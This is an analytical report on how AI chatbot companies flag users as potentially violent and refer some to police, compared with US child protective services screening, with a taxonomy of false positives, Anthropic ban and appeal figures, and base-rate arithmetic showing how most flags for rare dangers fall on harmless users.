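# Who bears the false positives when AI systems flag users as dangerous

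## How AI companies flag users, and how child protection handles reports

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what their users write for signs of violence and other misuse. Software or staff flag users, accounts or conversations as possibly dangerous. Staff review the flags, close some accounts, and occasionally make a police referral, meaning they report a user to the police without being asked. Some flagged users are dangerous, while others are lawful users, who have committed no crime and are planning none, whatever they have typed. Very little is public about who these lawful users are. In the United States, child protective services (CPS), the public agencies that investigate suspected child abuse and neglect, follow a similar sequence of suspicion, screening and investigation.

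Two recent cases show what is at stake when a company decides whether to report a user. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account whose owner had been writing about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the owner, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to police cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

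About a dozen OpenAI employees had reportedly debated whether to call the police (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting). Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company did not call the police because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary added that under its newer rules OpenAI would refer the same account if it came across it today. The ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT, and OpenAI found a second account only after the suspect's name became public.

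Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April. New lawsuits over the shooting followed in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). By then plaintiffs had brought more than 30 cases against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Suits like these punish a company for harm it failed to prevent, so any pressure they exert would probably lead to more police referrals.

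In the other case, the company did report the user. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and a review team read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so the charge concerns the messages themselves. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

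In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) weigh the risk that a company might fail to prevent an attack by keeping conversations private against the risk that disclosing them might bring the police to someone who typed threatening words to an AI but never prepared to act on them.

### The stages at an AI company

OpenAI describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety*, dated 28 April 2026, two months after the letter to Canada.

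Software does the initial detection. OpenAI uses several kinds of tools to examine what users write and how they behave. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as threats and non-threats, and reasoning models can analyze a passage at greater length. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprints of files with those of known forbidden files, and blocklists check content against fixed lists. Such a system must have a threshold, a level of suspicion at which the software raises a flag. O'Leary promised Canada that OpenAI would periodically reassess its thresholds for violence. The Florida investigators wrote only that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, which may be a simplification.

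A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material. OpenAI gives the reviewer the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time because, it acknowledges, automated systems can detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, treat it as low priority, send it for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.

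That last outcome combines two judgments. A reviewer can decide whether someone broke OpenAI's rules by comparing the text with a written policy, but deciding whether that person may attack someone requires a forecast. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff judged that the user of the Tumbler Ridge account had broken the rules, but that the evidence fell short of the company's threshold for telling the police.

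OpenAI says it aims to revoke a user's access immediately once it has found a bannable offense, and it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also allow unspecified "other penalties" instead of a ban. Some milder measures are now automatic. OpenAI announced at the end of October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Users can appeal enforcement decisions to OpenAI. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

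A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. Anthropic monitors some people for longer. According to The American Prospect, a political magazine, the company told the Wall Street Journal in July that it runs a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early, and the Journal found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people the company reported to police.

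OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It calls its criteria flexible, and may judge a danger imminent and credible even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. This is a looser test than the one O'Leary described for June 2025, when staff looked for credible and imminent *planning*. The shooting was not the only reason for the change, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria several months before the letter.

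The flexible test is hard to apply. When a threat names a victim, a weapon and a date, a reviewer can check those details for consistency and an officer knows what to look for. Without them, the reviewer has to infer imminence from tone, history and accumulated signals, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria that might reduce this disagreement. Anthropic's privacy policy gives the company even more discretion, allowing it to share personal data with police where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property.

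AI companies refer few of their users to the police. Constantin reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and the company has hundreds of millions of users.

Cheon and colleagues write that police may receive all or part of the conversation, along with account information. In a San Francisco case, Anthropic reported a man for telling Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights", but declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. Without the messages, officers have to assess a threat from the company's summary.

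Cheon and colleagues divide the path of a user's words into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the idea that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, so moving it to a new recipient or purpose needs a fresh justification. A user writes to get a reply. Software then scans the text for risks, an employee reads it to decide whether to report it, the police read it to prevent harm, and prosecutors may use it to punish. Because no single step looks large, Cheon and colleagues ask at each stage how far the information has moved from the original conversation. They argue that a justified police referral does not automatically justify using the same words as evidence in a prosecution.

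### What is not a police referral

Companies also send alerts to people in a user's life. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations. Since July 2026 it has also alerted them if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April OpenAI announced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact for the company to notify when the user may need support. Cheon and colleagues distinguish these alerts from police referrals because an alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into an investigative lead or evidence.

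Disclosure in answer to a warrant or an emergency request is also different, because the authorities already suspect someone and ask the company for information. In a police referral, the company identifies the suspect using its own criteria. The Stored Communications Act, the main US statute on when providers may hand over customers' messages, reflects this difference. Police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of messages, but a provider may volunteer it in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the act applies directly to chatbot companies and use its emergency exception only as a benchmark.

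### The stages of a child protection case

Child protection is a useful comparison because its agencies have counted the outcomes of the reports they receive for decades. Researchers have studied these reports closely, including who gets reported and how often investigators find nothing.

Each state has its own child protective services (CPS) system, which counties run in some states. States define abuse and neglect themselves, but must meet broad federal requirements to receive certain grants. Neglect, such as failing to provide food, supervision or medical care, accounts for far more cases than physical or sexual abuse.

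A case begins when somebody contacts CPS, usually by telephone. Every state obliges certain people to report suspected abuse or neglect, typically teachers, doctors, social workers and police officers, and some states extend the duty to all adults. People under this duty are mandated reporters. They need no proof, and a reasonable suspicion is usually enough. Relatives, neighbors and strangers can call too, in many places anonymously. The allegation is a hotline report. (Federal statistics call it a "referral", which has nothing to do with a police referral by an AI company.)

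A hotline worker records who the child is, where the family lives and what the caller saw or heard, and often looks up earlier reports about the family. The worker, frequently with a supervisor, then decides whether the allegation, if true, would meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect, whether the accused person is responsible for the child, and whether the agency has enough information to find the family. CPS screens out reports that fail these tests, though it may pass them to the police or another service. It screens in, or decides to act on, roughly half of the more than four million hotline reports a year. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the workers who make this choice have since 2016 also seen a risk score calculated from county records by software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST).

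CPS sets a deadline for first contact with the family, from a few hours if the child may be in immediate danger to several days if not. Many states send less serious reports down a separate track, where a caseworker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about whether abuse took place. The rest go to an investigator.

The investigator visits the home, often unannounced, interviews the parents and sees the child, sometimes at school before the parents know of the report. The investigator may check the child's body for injuries, looks at food, sleeping arrangements and hazards, and may call a teacher or a pediatrician. Parents can generally refuse entry unless the investigator has a court order or faces an emergency, but the agency may seek an order if they refuse.

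State law usually allows a month or two for all this. An investigator who finds enough evidence then substantiates the allegation. Most states require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the allegation is more likely true than not, which is a much lower standard than criminal conviction requires. The investigator and a supervisor normally make this finding without a judge. They also assess whether the child is safe now and how likely future harm is, so CPS, like OpenAI's reviewers, judges both what happened and what might happen.

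CPS can close the case at this point, even after substantiating the allegation. It may offer the family parenting classes, drug treatment or other services. Many states enter the parent's name in a central registry, which employers in child care and similar work consult. If the agency thinks the child is unsafe, it can ask a court to order supervision or place the child in foster care. In an emergency, many states let the agency remove the child first and go before a judge within days. In the most serious cases, a court can permanently end the parents' legal rights. Meanwhile, the police may run their own criminal investigation.

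### The two sequences compared

| Stage | AI company | Child protective services |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Software flags a conversation or account | A teacher, doctor, relative or stranger makes a hotline report |
| Screening | A reviewer reads the text in context, then dismisses the flag, acts on it or passes it up | A hotline worker compares the allegation with the legal definition and screens it in or out |
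| Investigation | Staff assess the risk from conversations and patterns of behavior, sometimes with experts | An investigator visits the home and interviews parents and child |
| Finding | The company decides whether the user broke its rules and whether the risk is imminent and credible | The investigator decides whether to substantiate the allegation and assesses future risk |
| Consequence | Warning signs lead to a ban, a pause or a police referral, and possibly to arrest and charges | Case closure, services, a registry entry, court supervision or foster care |

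AI flagging and child protection differ most at the investigation stage. A CPS investigator meets the people under suspicion and can check the refrigerator for food. OpenAI does not describe its reviewers speaking to users before deciding, so the first person to ask what a user meant may be a police officer.

An AI company also combines jobs that child protection divides among a teacher who reports, a hotline worker who screens, an investigator who makes a finding, and a judge who rules on removal. OpenAI detects, reviews, investigates and decides whether to call the police, all on its own authority. The two systems can therefore be compared in a second way. To the police, the company resembles a mandated reporter, an outside party whose suspicion officers have to check. The first comparison suits errors inside the company, such as a wrongful ban. The second fits better once the police are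 involved, because no one goes to the person's home before then.

Most hotline reports allege that something has happened or is happening to a particular child, so an investigator can look for evidence of it. But a police referral under the "imminent and credible" test concerns an attack that has not happened, by someone the company knows mainly through what they typed.

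## What counts as a false positive

A false positive is a flag on someone who does not fit the description behind it, and that description changes from stage to stage. Whether a police referral was a mistake therefore depends on what the company was claiming about the user. Anthropic designs its classifiers to detect "specific types of policy violations", according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), so a flag from the software amounts to a claim about a piece of text, while a police referral is a claim about a person and what they may do next.

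Flags based on hash-matching are easy to check, because anyone with access to the uploaded file and the hash database can repeat the comparison. They accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic (2026) sent in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Only 193 reports concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, where someone has to judge what a person is doing or about to do. Flags for violence usually need the same kind of judgment.

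When people call a flag for violence a false positive, they may mean any of four things:

- A rule error: the user broke no rule, and the software or the reviewer misread the text.
- An intent error: the user broke a rule, for instance by typing a threat, but did not mean to hurt anyone.
- An outcome error: the user did mean to hurt someone, but would never have done it.
- A response error: the user might really have hurt someone, but the ban or the police visit did nothing to prevent it.

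A reviewer can find a rule error by comparing the text with the policy. Identifying an intent error requires knowing the user's state of mind, and for an outcome error, what the user would have done without intervention. Identifying a response error requires knowing both what followed the response and what would have followed without it. A response error is not strictly a false positive, since the flag was right about the person, but it is on the list because the person still bears the consequences of a flag that protected nobody.

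Lawful users are by definition planning no crime, so wrongly flagging them cannot be an outcome error. These wrong flags are mainly rule errors and intent errors.

### Applying the four senses

A novelist asks a chatbot to write a scene in which a gunman gets into a school. If the company's rules allow violent fiction, flagging the scene is a rule error. If the novelist then asks how the character would build a bomb that works, the company may forbid the request whatever its purpose, because a real bomber could use the answer too. Banning the novelist would then be an intent error. Saying the request is for a book doesn't settle the matter, because people with worse motives can say the same. Anthropic trains its models to recognize harmful requests that users disguise as role-play. The reviewer sees only the chat and can't see facts outside it that would show the novelist is harmless, such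 as a contract with a publisher.

A man comes home from work and tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his boss. He has broken the AI company's rule against threats but didn't mean it, so the flag is an intent error. However, the felony charge in the Florida case rests on the messages themselves. If courts accept that typing a threat to a chatbot is a crime, someone who only vents will be harmless but not a lawful user.

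If a teenager role-plays a school shooting with invented characters in an invented town, the scene looks much like the novelist's. If the school is the teenager's own and the victims have classmates' names, a careful reviewer would worry, and the teenager may not know how serious they are. The four senses treat intent as something a user either has or lacks, but a teenager's intent may change from a daydream to a partial plan within a week.

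The Tumbler Ridge account shows how later events can change such a judgment. If its owner had never attacked anyone, a call to the police in June 2025 would have been classed as an intent error. After the shooting, nobody would call it that. Later events can prove that a warning would have been right, but they can't prove an intent error, because years without an attack don't show that the user never meant it.

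The hardest case to classify is a person whom the police stop in time. Officers might visit a man who has bought a rifle and chosen a date for an attack, and he hands over the rifle, gets treatment and hurts nobody. The records would show a flagged user who never attacked anyone, just as they would for a man who would have lost interest on his own. If a company counted every flag without a later attack as false, its apparent error rate would rise as its referrals got better at preventing attacks. It could also make the opposite mistake and count every such flag as an attack it had prevented.

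Evidence from the time of the flag, such as a receipt for a rifle, can help show whether the flag was a false positive. Beyond that, someone would have to compare flagged people who got a visit with similar flagged people who did not. AI companies are not known to have published any such comparison.

### The same difficulty in child protection

In January 2026, the Children's Bureau, a federal agency, published the states' child protection figures for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2024. States received an estimated 4.365 million hotline reports that year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to an analysis by Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that opposes recent efforts to scale back child protection. The total is an estimate because a few states do not report how many calls they screen out. The Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower total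 of 4,087,496, which appears to omit those calls. Child protective services completed responses to 2,058,720 reports and found 532,228 children to be victims of abuse or neglect.

The children in the screened-in reports divide as follows.

| Outcome | Share of children | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 15.8% | The investigator substantiated an allegation or, in some states, found reason to suspect abuse or neglect without being able to substantiate it |
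| Unsubstantiated | 56.2% | The investigator did not find enough evidence under state law |
| Alternative response | 13.9% | A caseworker assessed what the family needed, and nobody decided whether abuse or neglect took place |
| No alleged maltreatment | 11.8% | Nobody made an allegation about this child, but CPS looked into the household because of another child |
| Other | 2.2% | Includes cases CPS could not complete, often because it could not find the child, and allegations the caller knew to be untrue |

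These shares count a child once for every report. Counting each child only once raises the share of victims in fiscal 2023 from 15.8 to 17.7 percent, based on the totals in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025).

Subtracting 15.8 from 100 does not show that CPS was wrong about 84 percent of the children, because about 31 percent of those children were in the alternative response group or were not the subject of any allegation, so they had no finding that could be right or wrong. Among children for whom an investigator decided about an allegation, about 22 percent were victims. In some states, only a small minority of children receive a finding. The Virginia Department of Social Services' *CPS Fact Sheet SFY2024* reports that 74.6 percent of children were on the track where nobody makes a finding.

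The unsubstantiated group includes both allegations that may be true and allegations that are false. The Children's Bureau defines it as cases without enough evidence "to conclude or suspect" maltreatment, but states translate their own categories into the federal ones. Virginia calls an allegation unfounded when the evidence falls short of a preponderance, so an investigator who thinks there is a 45 percent chance that a father hit his son has to record the same result as one who is certain that the boy fell off his bicycle.

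Canadian researchers have used a middle category for such doubtful cases. In *Differentiating Between Substantiated, Suspected, and Unsubstantiated Maltreatment in Canada*, Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues (2009) compared the three-way system with the two-way one and warned that the choice can affect research findings, because researchers often use substantiation as a stand-in for maltreatment. Some American states also have a middle category, called "indicated", and federal statistics count those children as victims. A child in the same doubtful case could therefore be counted as a victim in one state but not in another, where the report would be recorded as unsubstantiated.

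All four errors have counterparts here. A teacher who mistakes a birthmark for a bruise causes a rule error. A mother who works nights and leaves her nine-year-old alone may meet a state's definition of neglect without meaning any harm, and the statute determines whether reporting her is an error. Texas recently narrowed its definition of neglect to require "blatant disregard" for the consequences and either actual harm or immediate danger, so its rule now covers part of the question of intent and part of the question of harm. New York raised its standard of proof from some credible evidence to a preponderance of the evidence. After changes like these, a report that would once have counted as correct may count as unsubstantiated, even though conditions in the home are the same.

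State figures for child maltreatment vary too much to reflect maltreatment alone. In fiscal 2024, Maine found 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey found 1.2. Child Welfare Monitor doubts that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much abuse and neglect as children in New Jersey.

Outcome errors are as hard to identify in child welfare cases as they are with AI users. Federal definitions allow an investigator to substantiate a *risk* of maltreatment, and if the agency then removes the child, nobody learns whether the parent would have maltreated the child.

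The death counts used in the argument over response errors are disputed. NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026), by an advocacy group that wants fewer removals, reports that known deaths from abuse and neglect fell by 12 percent in two years while entries into foster care fell by about six percent. If removing fewer children led to no additional deaths, some of the earlier removals probably protected nobody. Child Welfare Monitor replies that five states account for more than the entire latest decline in deaths, and that all five have acknowledged changes or errors in how they counted. The argument can't go further without reliable death counts, and even then two trends moving together would be weak evidence of cause.

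### What an unsubstantiated report is evidence of

Critics of CPS see the 56.2 percent as families the state investigated for nothing. Many also believe that callers often mistake poverty for neglect and that bias against parents of color affects who gets reported, according to Child Welfare Monitor, which disagrees. Shortly before fiscal 2024 began, Texas and Arkansas stopped accepting anonymous reports because legislators believed these reports were frivolous and traumatized families. Texas received about 16,000 fewer hotline reports that year. Child Welfare Monitor cites research that anonymous reports save lives.

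The critics have a solid point. In each of these cases an investigator had the power to visit the home and question the people in it, and still could not establish what the caller alleged. The allegation may still be true, because adults lie to investigators and a baby cannot describe what took place. Child Welfare Monitor lists several studies suggesting that decisions to substantiate are inaccurate, and there is no reason to think all the mistakes favor parents. Some families in the 15.8 percent are presumably false positives counted as true ones.

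Other researchers argue that an unsubstantiated report is nearly as strong a warning as a substantiated one. *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation* (Hussey, Marshall and colleagues, 2005) followed 806 children at four American sites. It compared children who had substantiated reports between the ages of four and eight with children whose reports in that period were unsubstantiated, using ten measures of behavior and development at age eight. None of the ten differed significantly between the groups, in the raw averages or after adjusting for the children's earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background.

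*Time to Leave Substantiation Behind* (Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake, 2009) used a national sample of families investigated in 1999 and 2000 to examine whether child protective services would hear about the same children again. Future risk was similar for substantiated and unsubstantiated cases. Children with a substantiated report were more likely to have another one later, but that difference faded once the analysis accounted for other features of the cases. The paper concluded that agencies should stop tying services to substantiation and should keep data on every case that is not clearly erroneous or malicious.

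CPS agencies already act as if an unsubstantiated report can reveal a need. According to CWLA, in fiscal 2024 they provided services after the investigation or assessment to 296,738 victims and to 583,698 children they had not found to be victims, though the larger group includes children in alternative response.

These studies make it hard to treat all unsubstantiated reports as noise. But there are two possible explanations for finding "no difference" between the two groups. The unsubstantiated families may have had serious problems that investigators failed to prove, or the substantiated families may have been less unusual than the label implies. *Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) gives some support to the second explanation. On measures of abuse risk, mothers with substantiated findings did not differ substantially from other mothers in the same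 communities once the researchers controlled for social and economic background. If both kinds of reported family resemble their neighbors, a report may mostly identify a poor neighborhood. Kohl and colleagues did find more repeat cases among children living in poverty. Hussey and colleagues studied a high-risk sample, in which even the children without a substantiated report had hard lives, and they called for replication in samples covering the full range of risk.

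Help from the agency could also have hidden a real difference. If children with substantiated reports got more services and the services worked, they may have caught up with the others by age eight. Hussey and colleagues wanted future studies to control for this. The case of the man who handed over his rifle has the same problem, because his good outcome makes the original warning look mistaken.

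Another problem with using later reports as a measure is that a new report is only a new suspicion. In *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, a study of children first reported for neglect, the lowest level of later contact was an allegation that CPS either did not investigate or did not substantiate. If a school wrongly reported a poor family twice, the second report would appear in the data as evidence that the first was well founded.

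A related worry is that families who receive services get reported again because more professionals are watching them. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* tested whether social service and mental health professionals made an unusually large share of the repeat reports on such families, and dismisses the worry in its subtitle as "A Tempest in a Teapot". That is some reassurance about caseworkers and therapists, but it does not address reports from the school, which was watching the family before CPS arrived.

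So the share of investigated families who had done nothing wrong is unknown. It is surely larger than the small share of cases in which CPS caught the caller lying, and the unsubstantiated majority is too mixed to give the number. The disagreement affects whether agencies should keep unsubstantiated reports on file. If Kohl and colleagues are right, deleting them discards useful warnings. But if a neighbor reported a family out of spite and left no clear signs of malice, keeping the report makes the next wrong one more believable.

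### What Anthropic's ban counts measure

AI companies publish much less than child protection agencies do. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans had fallen from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals |
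|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 0.14% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 0.37% | 10.6% |

A false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the company flags. Calculating it requires the number of harmless users who kept their accounts as well as the number who lost them. Everyone in this table had lost an account, so neither percentage is a false positive rate. At most, these figures could be used to estimate how many bans were wrong, which bears on precision, the share of flagged people who really are dangerous.

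The 0.12 percent figure is a weak guide to how many bans were mistaken, because it treats every unappealed ban as correct, and in late 2025 more than 96 percent of bans went unappealed. Some of those users knew they were guilty, but others may have opened a new account or switched to another chatbot. With an unappealed ban, as with an alternative response case in child protection, nobody goes back to decide whether the suspicion was true.

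The 3.3 percent success rate for appeals covers only the banned users who appealed. If they were a random sample of all banned users, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, then about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans were wrong. But innocent users may be more likely to appeal, which would make 3.3 percent too high for bans as a whole. Or the most persistent appellants may be spammers who want their accounts back, which would make it too low.

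Many bans also have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location and violating the terms of service among the reasons for a ban. A traveler who signs up in an unsupported country can lose an account without having written anything violent. Anthropic does not break down its bans by reason, so the table could include anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand bans for violence.

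The jump to 11.4 million bans in early 2026 doesn't show whether Claude's users became more dangerous, since mass sign-ups by spammers or tighter enforcement of regional limits could have caused it. The rise in successful appeals, from 3.3 to 10.6 percent, is more suggestive because it may mean that Anthropic was banning people more carelessly. It may also mean that reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

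Finally, an appeal asks the company to reconsider a decision under its own rules, so a reversal will mostly correct a rule error. If Anthropic bans the man who typed that he was going to kill his boss, and he explains that he was only angry, a reviewer can believe him and still uphold the ban because he did break the rule. The table would then show one ban, one appeal and no reversal, just as it would if he had been planning a murder.

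## Why most flags for rare dangers fall on harmless people

Very few chatbot users are planning an attack. When software scans millions of people to find those few, even a low error rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

The base rate is the share of all screened users who are dangerous. When it is very low, a detector can have poor precision (the share of flagged users who are dangerous) even if its false positive rate (the share of harmless users who are flagged) is tiny. A detector that wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

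### A hypothetical detector

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack in the coming year. The software catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers then read every flagged account, clear 99 percent of the harmless people, and report 90 percent of the planners to the police.

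| Stage | Planners | Harmless people | Planners as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred to the police | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

About one in 1,100 flagged users is planning an attack. After review, about one in 13 of the people reported to the police is planning one. "Harmless" here means only that someone is not planning an attack, so the man who typed that he was going to kill his boss counts as a false positive even though he broke the company's rules.

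The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × share of dangerous people caught) ÷ (base rate × share of dangerous people caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The flags in the example are still informative. The software flags 90 percent of planners and 0.1 percent of other people, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 900. A reviewer's decision to refer the user multiplies them by another 90. Together these raise the odds 81,000-fold, but only from about one in a million to about 1 to 12. For half the referrals to be right, reviewers would have to clear about 99.92 percent of the harmless people they review, referring roughly 81 instead of 1,000. The example assumes they clear 99 percent, and even that may be generous, since they see only the harmless people whose writing looked most suspicious to the software.

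When police ask a company about a particular user, that person is usually more likely to be dangerous than a typical user, because police already have some reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. If the user has just threatened a neighbor, a violent passage in the account is stronger evidence of danger than the same passage found by scanning everyone's accounts.

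Child maltreatment is also much more common than the one-in-a-million danger assumed here. Even New Jersey, with only 1.2 known victims per 1,000 children in fiscal 2024, has a rate 1,200 times as high, and child protective services (CPS) mostly looks at families somebody has reported. The share of CPS investigations that substantiate an allegation is therefore a poor guide to how many police referrals by AI companies would prove right.

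### How small differences between groups grow

Now suppose the errors are uneven. The software wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the harmless people in one tenth of the users, and 0.078 percent of those in the rest. The overall false positive rate is still about 0.1 percent, so a company that published only the average would report nothing unusual. But the smaller group now receives 30 percent of the wrong flags, or 30,000 out of about 100,000.

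Reviewers can widen the gap. If they clear 98 percent of the wrong flags in the smaller group and 99 percent in the other, they refer 600 harmless people from the smaller group to the police and 702 from everyone else. The smaller group, a tenth of the users, then accounts for about 46 percent of the wrong referrals. The one-point difference in clearance rates doubles the share of wrong flags that get through.

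The burden on any group is:

burden = harmless members × false positive rate × share of wrong flags that reviewers do not clear × cost per case

Because the terms multiply, moderate differences at several stages can produce a large one. The software wrongly flags people in the smaller group nearly four times as often as other users, and reviewers refer twice the share of those wrongly flagged people to the police, so a harmless member of the group is about 7.7 times as likely to be referred. If a wrong referral also did twice as much damage to someone in that group, the group would bear 63 percent of the total harm.

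Even if planners were equally common in both groups, and the software and reviewers were equally good at catching them, about 1.3 percent of the people referred from the smaller group would be planners, compared with 9.4 percent of those referred from the rest. Whether such a gap is unjustified depends partly on the measure of fairness used.

The harm of a false positive depends on the stage it reaches. Even when reviewers clear a user, a stranger has read that user's private conversations. If that were a hundredth as bad as a wrong police referral, a company that read the chats of 100,000 harmless people and wrongly referred 1,000 of them would do equal harm at each stage, and counting only the referrals would miss half the total.

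The false positive rate in the formula is also a rate per person, while software may check one message or conversation at a time. If the error rate is five in a million per conversation, a user who has 200 conversations a year has about a 0.1 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, and a heavy user who has 2,000 has about a 1 percent chance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely, because a person who writes crime fiction one day will probably write more of it the next.

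### What a stricter threshold misses

A company can cut wrong flags by requiring stronger signs before the software flags someone, but it will then miss more planners. The table below extends the invented example to four thresholds and keeps the reviewers' accuracy the same.

| Threshold | Share of planners the software flags | Share of harmless people the software flags | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Planners missed |
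|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97% | 1% | 87 | 10,000 | 13 |
| Original example | 90% | 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 54 | 100 | 46 |
| Very strict | 30% | 0.001% | 27 | 10 | 73 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the original one spares 9,000 harmless people a referral and misses six more planners, or well over a thousand people spared for each planner missed. The next step, to the strict threshold, spares 900 people and misses 27 more planners, or about 33 people for each planner. The last step spares only about three people for each planner missed. Someone who thinks missing a planner is as bad as a hundred wrong referrals would choose the original threshold over the loose or strict one.

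That reasoning treats every referred planner as an attack prevented. If the police stopped only one planned attack in three, choosing the original threshold over the strict one would put about 100 more harmless people through a referral for each additional attack prevented. Some planners would also have given up on their own, which raises the figure further.

The reviewers also apply a threshold. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's management decided against a police referral, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. If the user was already planning the attack, the company missed her at the review stage, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. OpenAI has since loosened its test for referrals. If the reviewers in the example did the same, and referred 95 percent of planners while clearing 98 percent of harmless people,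 the police would hear about four or five more planners and 1,000 more harmless people.

Anthropic seems to have had a low threshold for reporting threats against itself. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats made in conversations with Claude. It gave police those users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. A company might reasonably prefer nine wrong reports to one missed attack on its employees, but the users it reports have no say in that choice.

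Companies can reduce the trade-off by keeping the strict threshold for police referrals and using looser ones for milder responses. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). A harmless user who is wrongly flagged this way loses some useful answers.

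Some restrictions don't require flagging anyone. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. This avoids singling anyone out by mistake, but historians of mass shootings will get worse answers.

### If more users are dangerous than the example assumes

Dangerous people are plausibly more common among users who write about violence, but the example's arithmetic already allows for that higher base rate. Suppose that a million users write about violence, that they include all the planners, and that the software flags no one else. The base rate in that million is 100 times higher than among all users. But all 100,000 wrong flags also fall on the million, so the software flags 10 percent of the harmless people in it, and precision is still 0.09 percent. The calculated precision would change only if someone applied the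 false positive rate measured on all users to the million alone.

The objection is stronger if it means that there are more planners overall. If 10,000 of the 100 million users are planners, and everything else is as in the original example, the software flags 9,000 planners and still about 100,000 harmless people. About 92 percent of its flags are wrong. Reviewers refer 8,100 planners and 1,000 harmless people to the police, so 89 percent of the people they refer are planners.

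Whether most police referrals fall on harmless people depends on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows. In the example, most referrals are wrong if there are fewer than about 1,235 planners, or roughly one user in 81,000. The definition of danger matters a lot, because a company that also looks for stalking and for threats within families will find many more dangerous users than one looking only for mass shooters.

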